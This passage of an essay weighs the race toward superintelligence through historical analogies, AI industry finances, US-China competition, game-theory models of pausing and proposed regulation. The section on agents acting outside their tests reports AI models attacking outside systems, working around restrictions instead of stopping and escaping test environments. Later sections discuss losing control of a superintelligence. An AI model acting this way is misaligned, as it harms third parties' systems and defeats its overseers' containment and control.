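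The MAUD report followed in July. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it held that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years, soon enough to affect the war. The report's text, on the Nuclear Museum's website, notes that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, a substance used in atomic research, and that any capable physicist was likely to think of the British approach. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, recounts that Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, asked another committee under Compton to check the British findings.

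James Conant, Bush's colleague, had wanted to shelve the project until after the war. In September 1941, the plans for a definite weapon changed his mind. "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," he said, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014). In November, the new committee agreed that a bomb was feasible.

The United States committed itself to building the atomic bomb before anyone had produced a nuclear chain reaction, which happened in December 1942. By 1944 the project was taking up 0.4% of American GDP, and the first test wasn't until July 1945. Premise 4, read strictly, would have ruled out much of this spending, but the people who went ahead without proof turned out to be right that a bomb was feasible.

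They were wrong about the rival. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a project on the American scale. It never came close to a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Franklin Roosevelt about German research in 1939, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. His attitude matches the middle column of the game, where racing makes sense only against another racer. But he would have held back because of the nature of the weapon, not because he doubted it would work.

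A critic of the atomic bomb project in 1941 would have done better to ask what the Germans were actually doing than to argue that the bomb was unproven, because its feasibility was the strongest part of the case for the project. The United States misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s, when it believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 of them and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

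The comparison with superintelligence is weaker on feasibility. By late 1941, physicists could measure how uranium behaved and calculate roughly how much a bomb would need. In the talk on Idle Words, Ceglowski mentions another calculation, which reassured the Los Alamos scientists that a test wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust it because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has an equivalent theory of intelligence for calculating how much computing power a superintelligence would need.

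### The Strategic Defense Initiative

President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative after a speech in March 1983 in which he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The program was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with lasers and particle beams, some of them based in space. Physics allows a laser to shoot down a missile, but it was doubtful that anyone could build a system powerful and reliable enough to stop a massive attack.

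In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society published an assessment of the beam weapons. It estimated that every existing candidate needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. Even in the best circumstances, the group said, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn enough to judge whether such weapons would be effective and could survive an attack.

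The physicists compared the performance the weapons required with the performance achieved, and concluded that nobody could yet make a sensible decision to deploy them. They didn't call the weapons impossible. Their conclusion was much more useful than a bare statement that the weapons were unproven, because the government learned from it how far it had to go and roughly how long it would be before it knew more. It justified continued research, but not a commitment to build the shield. The United States ended the programme in 1993, after spending about $30 billion, without having built a shield.

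Following premise 4 would have worked out better here than it did with the bomb, at least for anyone who wanted to deploy the beam weapons quickly. But the shield was as unproven in 1983 as the bomb had been in 1940, so knowing that both were unproven couldn't have helped anyone predict which would succeed. The projects differed in how the estimates changed when experts looked more closely. The bomb turned out to need little enough uranium to carry in an aircraft, while the beam weapons still fell short by a factor of a hundred after four years of well-funded work.

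A missile shield also had to defeat an opponent who would try to get round it. Soviet scientists advised their government that decoys and extra warheads could overwhelm a shield for much less than it would cost to build. Building a superintelligence is more like building the bomb in this respect, because the physics of uranium and the mathematics of AI don't change in response to what the builders do. But a decisive strategic advantage has to hold up against rivals who will do whatever they can to escape it. A company could therefore build superintelligence and still find, as Fearon expects, that countermeasures keep it from gaining that advantage.

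The nearest equivalent in AI to the physicists' hundredfold gap would be an estimate of how far current systems fall short of superintelligence in the tasks that bring power over rivals. METR's time horizons provide part of that estimate for software. Nobody has yet agreed on what to measure for strategy, persuasion and most other work that depends on judgement.

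## What the race gains and costs if superintelligence never arrives

Suppose superintelligence never arrives. AI improves for a few more years and then levels off, still behind the best people in many fields, and nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage. If premise 2 is right, everyone who raced will have borne the costs for nothing, because only superintelligence could have justified them.

Most people in the industry would reply that AI can be useful without being superintelligent. Companies already compete for paying customers, and governments want better medicines, factories and weapons.

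This reply justifies building AI, but not necessarily racing. Imagine a company that would spend $100 billion on data centres over five years to serve its customers. Because its directors believe superintelligence is near, it instead spends $160 billion in three years and shortens its safety tests. If superintelligence never comes, the first $100 billion may still have been well spent. Premise 2 concerns the other $60 billion, the hurry and the shorter tests. Outsiders can't separate the two amounts in a real company's accounts, because the same chips can answer customers' questions and train the next model. They can only ask how much of the spending could be covered by income from ordinary products.

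### A company that sells only AI

Anthropic's accounts help answer this question because the company, unlike Google, has no advertising business to cover its losses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blames short-term contracts for computing power, which cost much more than its long-term ones. The expenses also include $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

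Anthropic's losses have fallen sharply relative to its revenue, which weakens part of the case that AI is a financial bubble. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculated that the company lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, more than twice Uber's rate in 2016. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss was about three cents per dollar of revenue.

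Anthropic's present sales are a much weaker justification for its future spending commitments. These commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, total about $895 billion, or thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this, roughly a year's revenue at that pace, falls due within twelve months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

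Anthropic can afford all this only if it keeps growing fast. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, and four more quarters at that rate would bring quarterly revenue to about $79 billion. But revenue had risen 144% the quarter before, so growth is already slowing. A company that merely expected demand to multiply would sign similar contracts, so the commitments don't prove that Anthropic is betting on superintelligence.

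### What customers get for the money

Revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, but they may not get their money's worth. A consultant told the news site Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Anthropic's Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic would have counted that spending as revenue like any other sale.

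AI should be most useful in software, because models are so good at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described the study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

People still have to decide what a program should do, review the code and fix what breaks. If those jobs take as long as before, writing far more code produces only a few more finished programs. A 30% rise in releases is still a large gain by the standards of most office technology. The flat downloads are harder to interpret, because people have limited time for new apps, and a company that writes software for its own staff may never offer it for download. But they give some reason to doubt that customers are getting 30% more value,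 let alone 180%.

*New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), a report by the consultancy Bain, concludes that higher productivity alone won't justify the investment and that AI will also have to create new sources of growth.

### How much spending ordinary products could justify

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Callum Williams of *The Economist* compared several independent estimates, including one by Bernstein and Cummings, of the additional AI revenue these companies need to justify their spending. The estimates ranged from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030, five to six times what the companies earn from AI now.

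Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. It expects six hyperscalers to spend $1.73 trillion in 2026 and 2027, the financial journalist 赵 reports in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. To earn a 15% return on that spending, they would need about $1.42 trillion in revenue from 2028 to 2030, or about $470 billion a year. Covering only running costs and equipment depreciation would take $920 billion over those three years.

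Goldman's figure is so much lower partly because it leaves out the $4.14 trillion that the bank expects the companies to spend between 2028 and 2030. If the companies needed revenue in the same proportion to that spending, the figure would rise by about $1.1 trillion a year.

Goldman's main evidence that the companies can reach its target is their order books. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had $1.69 trillion in cloud orders by mid-2026, well above the roughly $1 trillion those three would need. However, a large share of the orders comes from a few AI laboratories that depend on investors to pay their bills. The orders presumably include part of Anthropic's $895 billion, so Goldman's evidence that the hyperscalers will be paid depends on the same uncertain growth as Anthropic's own plans. Morgan Stanley estimates returns of 25% to 50% on investment in generative AI. 赵 notes that the banks'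 figures hold only if the price of computing power stays near its present level, and that price has begun to come under pressure.

Ordinary products could therefore plausibly pay for the spending of 2026 and 2027, if AI revenue roughly doubles and prices hold. The longer plans require much more. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) cites an estimate of $10.3 trillion by 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, which is a larger share than the United States spent on its railways, motorways or electric grid. Present products can't justify spending on that scale, but AI could justify it without becoming superintelligent. A system that could reliably do a week of ordinary office work, including the parts that depend on judgement, might be enough.

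Premise 2 is therefore too strong, because useful AI could repay much of the investment without surpassing the best humans. The weaker claim that useful AI doesn't justify the *hurry* still holds. Cummings told Axios that he expected trillions of dollars in profits eventually, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline that is required to justify the investments".

Building too early is expensive because chips lose their value quickly. A company that buys them five years before customers need them will have to buy them again, whereas a railway company that built too early still had its track when customers came. According to Goldman, about 70% of the hyperscalers' spending goes on computing equipment with a useful life of five years, and 30% on land and buildings. Some sceptics think three years is more realistic for the chips.

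Investors have so far rejected warnings that AI is a bubble. Bernstein and Cummings (2026) acknowledge in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* that AI companies' shares have risen by more than 25% since the two first called AI a bubble in October 2025. Investors may be right, or they may each expect to sell before the others do.

### What a temporary lead is worth

The case for hurrying depends on what being first is worth. In an ordinary market, a lead is worth the extra profit it brings while it lasts, plus the value of the customers who stay afterwards. If the best model earns its owner an extra $1 billion a month and rivals catch up in six months, the lead is worth $6 billion plus the value of those customers. A lead that short can't justify almost unlimited spending, as a permanent advantage over everyone else could.

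Leads in AI have been short. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's top models trailed America's by "several months or more" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony for the Brookings Institution, a think tank). That month, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to figures from the payments company Ramp.

Catching up is also cheaper than leading. A company can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. American labs accuse several Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale, although Kyle Chan thinks it explains only part of China's progress. Followers can also give their models away. Bernstein and Cummings report that large firms such as AT&T are switching more of their work to free open-source models. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million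 between the second and third quarters.

A leader could keep customers by making it hard for them to leave. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic needs to become so embedded in its clients' work that switching would be almost impossible. Being first helps, because a client that has built its systems around one supplier has a reason to stay. But the reward would then be a strong position in the software business, which several companies could share.

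Governments may have better reasons to hurry. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that a lead in AI matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. Its example is a China with AI that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways the United States could not detect or repair. Such a gap would be dangerous even if it lasted only a few months and the AI were bad at everything else. It would justify urgent work on cyber defence, but it wouldn't mean a country needed the best model at every task. Turning a good model into drones also takes minerals, factories and trained soldiers, so a lead on a benchmark isn't enough.

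### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to think that a lead in models is worth little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI, though important, will change society only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it, probably over decades.

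"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing better methods from developing products, and both from adoption. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. A manufacturer that bought the best motor a few months before its competitors would have gained almost nothing from the head start.

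If AI follows this pattern, the country that uses it most widely and well will benefit most, regardless of where the best model comes from. In an interview for the Harvard Kennedy School, a researcher on American and Chinese AI similarly said that the end game was "diffusion", the spread of AI through the economy and society, rather than AGI. The study of programmers also fits the pattern, since coding sped up much more than the rest of the work.

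Anthropic's sales fit the comparison with electric motors less well. Its revenue rose twelvefold in one year, which is very fast adoption, though paying for AI is easier than reorganising a company around it. AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, for example by rewriting old software to work with new systems, which an electric motor could never do. And some uses need hardly any adoption. One mathematician working with an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without any change in how universities work.

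Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for hospitals, schools and government offices, where mistakes hurt people and rules change slowly. It is weaker for hacking and AI research, where a small group can start using a new model the same day. Those are the fields that matter most to people who believe in the race. But if AI levels off, adopting it quickly in AI research doesn't lead to a runaway advantage, so most of AI's value depends on the fields that adopt it slowly.

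### Whether China is in the same race

A defender of America's race to superintelligence could say that China leaves the United States no choice. This argument is much stronger if China is trying to build superintelligence than if it mainly wants better factories.

Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, and their national programmes promote its use in manufacturing, health care, education and government. China does have what he calls a "Manhattan Project-like program", but it aims to make the country self-sufficient in computer chips. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, adds that Beijing favours models that are cheap, open to download and easy to export, because the leading AI power may not be the one with the most capable model. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that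 the most capable models will bring an unassailable advantage, and China as betting on wide adoption and on integrating AI into physical systems.

China's strategy has had some success. Developers on the site Hugging Face now download Chinese models more than American ones, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Some Americans want to copy the strategy. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Mike Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations asking whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line". CSIS warns that the contrast between the two countries' approaches hides problems on both sides, including uncertainty about whether either can get its industries to adopt AI.

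Other evidence suggests that China could join a race to superintelligence, or that parts of it already have. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of achieving AGI. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China can pursue the most advanced AI and deploy it widely at the same time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns that if projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party took the lead, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Beijing has no plans to slow down. Rapley (2026) writes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that, in Beijing's view, Americans who fear their own AI are welcome to stop building it.

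A country can refuse to slow down without racing, and Amodei's example concerns weapons that don't require superintelligence. The harder problem is that China's behaviour may reflect its constraints more than its preferences. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. American export controls also keep the best chips out of China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different priorities to these constraints as well as to government policy. A country that can't win on computing power has good reason to emphasise efficiency and adoption, whatever its leaders think about superintelligence.

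The evidence suggests that China's government is not now racing to superintelligence in the strict sense, but it might start if it had more chips or came to believe that the United States was about to succeed. One warning sign would be an order to pool the country's scarce chips in a single laboratory instead of spreading them across its industries.

### How talk of a race creates one

American beliefs about China could help bring about that change. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how people in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 model after its release in January 2025. It covers official American texts, Chinese state media, and the discussion sites Reddit in the United States and Zhihu in China.

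DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips that the manufacturer had slowed down to comply with export controls. American officials saw a gap in the controls and a reason to tighten them, while Chinese state media took the model as proof that the controls had failed. Reddit users talked mostly about Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

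Liu and Widder conclude that officials help create the race they describe. Officials use claims about a race to authorise spending and restrictions, then point to the resulting data centres and controls as evidence that a race is under way. DeepSeek's R1 model needed far less computing power than people had thought necessary, which could have been a reason to build fewer data centres, but American officials argued for building them faster.

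This is good evidence that both sides interpreted the same event to fit what they already believed. It doesn't show that the rivalry is imaginary, because governments can exaggerate a real competition.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised a similar worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of describing AI as a race from the dangers of racing and of someone winning. The description alone can make cooperation harder and encourage other countries to start racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. In the game with p = 0.08, suspicion alone could push two cautious countries into racing, and talk of a race feeds that suspicion.

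The race could also start a war, even if AGI is impossible. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### Energy, rules and export controls

The race is also already adding to demand for electricity. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. That would be about 9% of the country's total demand, or roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. Not all of this demand comes from the race, since data centres also store photographs and run banking systems, and ordinary AI products would need many of them anyway. If AI levelled off, the new power stations could supply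 homes and electric cars, but some people would already have paid higher bills or lived beside hastily built plants.

Competition with China is also a common argument for changing rules. Kyle Chan urges American officials to simplify permits for power and data centres, pointing out that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. OpenAI has used the competition to argue against restrictions on copyrighted material.

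Some of these changes may be good ideas whatever China does. Slow permits for power lines, for example, are a problem even without AI. One test of a proposal is whether it would still be worthwhile if no rival existed. If it would, the race is only a selling point. If not, its supporters need to show that speed justifies giving up what the rule protects, which is much harder if superintelligence never arrives.

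The value of export controls depends even more on whether superintelligence is coming. Kyle Chan says the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. Nvidia alone held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 domestic chips made up about 41% of it. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, a few years' delay could decide who built it. If it never arrives, the delay matters much less, and the United States may have helped create a strong competitor in one of its most important industries. The controls also have an ordinary military purpose that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

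### AI agents that acted outside their tests

Premise 1 also covers harm to people who have nothing to do with AI companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had acted on real websites without its staff intending it, during tests and internal use. Some belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

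Newport blames OpenAI's incident mainly on belief in superintelligence, which he thinks makes people care less about the damage they do while pursuing it. But commercial pressure could explain it too. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, while cutting prices and trying to keep customers from leaving. A company in that position would want impressive results quickly, whatever its staff believed about superintelligence.

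A reader commented under Newport's essay that the beliefs of two unusual companies could not be the whole explanation, because models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also escaped from their test environments. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Meta is also pursuing superintelligence, and an escape shows that a test environment was insecure but doesn't show why its builders were careless.

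The same reader argued that companies have to test agents that work for long periods without supervision, because criminals and hostile states will use such agents anyway. That is a fair reason to run the tests, since a company that never measured its model's hacking ability would be more reckless. But it doesn't justify connecting the agents to other people's systems. Anthropic cut off internet access after the incidents, so it could presumably have done so before them.

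Commercial pressure and belief in superintelligence are difficult to separate as motives, because the belief also attracts investors. Separating them would require internal records showing who decided to run a test with weak containment and what they hoped to gain. Commercial pressure would have been enough to cause the incidents, and the belief may have made that pressure worse.

How to prevent the next incident depends on why companies take these risks. If the main cause is belief in superintelligence, persuading companies to give up on it should make them more careful. If the main cause is commercial pressure, they would go on taking the same risks to sell better software. Rules requiring companies to isolate dangerous tests, and to pay for any outside damage the tests cause, would help in either case.

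## The opposite objection: superintelligence is feasible and racing for it is too dangerous

Many opponents of the race think superintelligence may well be feasible, or at least grant it for the sake of argument. They worry more that someone will build it hastily than that no one will manage to build it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue from two assumptions that supporters of the race already hold. One is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

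The military assumption requires AI to increase a country's military power suddenly, because a gradual increase would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. The increase must also overcome nuclear deterrence, because a rival with a few surviving missiles could still threaten the winner's cities.

A jump like that would terrify the rival. Suppose Chinese leaders learn that an American laboratory is a year away from it. If they wait, the United States may gain permanent power over them, so a limited attack on its data centres could seem less risky. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid provoking such an attack, but think none would help much. Chinese leaders might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing. The United States might try to keep its project secret, but it would struggle to hide the chips and electricity involved.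 Or Chinese leaders might not attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the American model, the United States loses its lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

Winning would also be dangerous. A machine that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, if its builders lost control. The sudden jump makes losing control more likely, since engineers would have little time to check whether their methods of control still worked. If the builders kept control, the few people giving the orders would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, and could stage a coup. A coup would undermine the usual reason for wanting America to win, which is to protect democracy.

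Supporters of the race can't easily answer this argument by saying that AI will improve slowly enough to be safe, because their case relies on a sudden jump in capability to make winning decisive. But the argument doesn't show how likely each danger is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how hard superintelligence would be to control.

They even give an example in which a rational government would go ahead. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice. An agreement that cut China's chance to 5% would make restraint safer, so the decision depends heavily on whether such agreements can work.

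### Whether the winner would dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would bring a decisive advantage. In their example, a country whose AI is at ability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The advantage therefore depends on the size of the lead, and a large lead is hard to keep. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies reach about level 2 or 3, while keeping out the most determined state spies takes level 5. A rival that can't steal the model can still sabotage or bomb the data centre.

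An intelligence explosion could open a wide gap between countries before anyone reacted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such speed would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the AI, and then no country would hold the advantage. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

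They adjust the payoffs of their prisoner's dilemma accordingly. The dangers lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, and doubts about domination lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. The benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research, raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Each side now does best by holding back if the other does, and by racing if the other races. The numbers are only illustrative, but this result depends on the last change. Without it, racing alone would be worth as much as mutual restraint, and racing would still be better than holding back if the other side raced, so a country could never do worse by racing.

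Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose the race, a danger that supporters of racing tend to overlook. If China isn't racing yet, as they believe, an American push for superintelligence could provoke the race that Americans say they must not lose.

They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive war. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to attack a nuclear power for running what looked like ordinary data centres. This disbelief makes war less likely, but it leaves governments unprepared for AI that escapes control. A visible intelligence explosion could end the disbelief quickly. War could also start through miscalculation, because nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and both sides might expect to win.

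### The racers' reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He doesn't deny the danger, but argues that only a country with a comfortable lead would have time to be careful. A country two years ahead could spend six months making its AI safe, while one a week ahead could not. The leading country could then organise international safety rules from a position of strength.

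Supporters of the race also say that rivals won't stop. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute pointed to a plan to reach superintelligence that the head of Alibaba had announced the month before, and concluded that stopping would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

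Some people who want to slow down accept part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a slower pace but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

The racers are right that one country's restraint achieves little if a less careful country takes its place. But Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a lot going well. Rendall and colleagues point out that China would have to let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and then either accept American rules or become unable to resist without unbearable losses. An American government would also have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the present one would. Any government that races would face this problem, because one that believes its survival depends on its lead will be reluctant to give up six months of it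 for safety.

The claim that a rival won't stop is a stronger argument against stopping alone than against an agreement to stop. Alibaba's plans are one company's, and they don't show what China's government would do if the United States offered to stop too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, a case they consider unrealistic. But it is realistic that a rival will *probably* race.

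How much trust an agreement needs depends on how much both sides gain from it. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1 to each. A side that races alone gets 2, and the side that held back gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when 10q > 2q + (1 − q), which means q > 1/9. A country should then hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back.

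Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide enough confidence, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. This argument was more convincing in 2024. The largest data centres now also serve ordinary customers, so a photograph can show that a company *could* be training a superintelligence but not that it is. Better algorithms may also eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. An agreement would therefore need inspectors who could see what the chips were doing, which rivals would find much harder to accept.

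### When a pause is in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to work out when a country would stop racing for purely selfish reasons. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control, in which case both countries lose C. Pausing removes this risk but makes a country less likely to win. After a safe win, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. σ measures how uncertain the contest is. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

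If the countries are equally capable, each prefers to pause when the other pauses if

C > (W/0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

and prefers to pause even when the other races if

C > (0.85W/0.3) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1

| W | σ | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

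In the first row, both countries race if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, each should do what it expects the other to do. Human extinction could easily be more than nine times as bad as victory is good, but governments act on the dangers they believe in. The paper accepts that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present, though it cites expert warnings and opinion polls as signs that the perceived harm of a disaster is rising.

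Unequal countries are a harder case. Suppose W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and one country would have an 88% chance of winning if both followed the same policy. When C is 3, the leader prefers to pause whatever the other does. The follower races anyway because cutting corners is its only real hope of winning, and this is the outcome American opponents of a pause fear.

"Pause" also has a weaker meaning in the model than usual, because when both countries pause, one still wins and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. The model therefore supports slow, careful development. A permanent ban would need a separate argument, because both countries would have to give up the prize.

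In the paper's model, σ measures doubt about which country will win, because the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100% and so one of them always builds superintelligence. The paper nevertheless describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and concludes that such uncertainty makes a pause more attractive. Adding a chance that nobody can build it would change nothing, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Doubt about feasibility favours a pause only if racing itself lowers the countries' payoffs, and in this model it doesn't.

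### Two objections to the same race

Newport and Dung both oppose the race, but they would disagree about where it leads. Newport thinks companies are causing harm in pursuit of a fairy tale, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider what happens if superintelligence is built. The two positions are compatible if the sceptic says only that nobody has shown superintelligence can be built, since something unproven can still be likely enough to fear, but not if the sceptic says it won't be built.

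An opponent of the race could try to combine the two objections by arguing that racing risks war and loss of control if superintelligence is within reach, and wastes money and still does damage if it isn't. Racing would then be a mistake either way, so nobody would have to settle the question of feasibility first.

The argument that racing is too dangerous if superintelligence is feasible and wasteful if it isn't is stronger than either objection alone, but both halves have to hold. The claim about danger fails if a rival is sure to race and its victory would be worse than the dangers of racing. Racing also isn't wasteful if it speeds up ordinary AI enough to justify the resources spent. Even if both halves hold, the harm and the waste have to be weighted by their probabilities. A campaigner who tells one audience that superintelligence will kill them and another that it is a fantasy is counting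 both in full. Someone who gives superintelligence a 30% chance should count 30% of the harm it would bring and 70% of the waste if it never comes.

The two objections can undermine each other politically. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have less reason to support rules against it. Rendall and colleagues make a similar criticism of Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something "we cannot currently conceive of" and seems to discount the threat for that reason. They answer that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares relying on AI to fail with "driving towards the cliff but we're bound to run out of gas". The comparison is fair to sceptics who oppose all regulation, but less fair to Newport, who also wants to slow AI development.

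Warnings about superintelligence can backfire. Critics say they advertise the technology, since a machine that could overpower every army sounds worth having. Similarly, Einstein's 1939 warning about German atomic research helped start the American bomb project. Warnings can also be good for business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

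This doesn't make the warnings false, but their emphasis matters. Generals have a reason to want superintelligence first if they hear that it would bring world domination, but a reason to hesitate if they hear that nobody might be able to control it.

### Pacing, limiting and banning

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require AI companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The law would also let the government block risky training. Its most novel part, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version.

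Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's call in September, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit.

Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about an earlier bill that Anthropic had drafted. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for the leading companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The threshold supports his concern, since a thousand H100 chips running at full speed would reach it in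 about four months, and many start-ups could rent that many. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold as the leading models grow.

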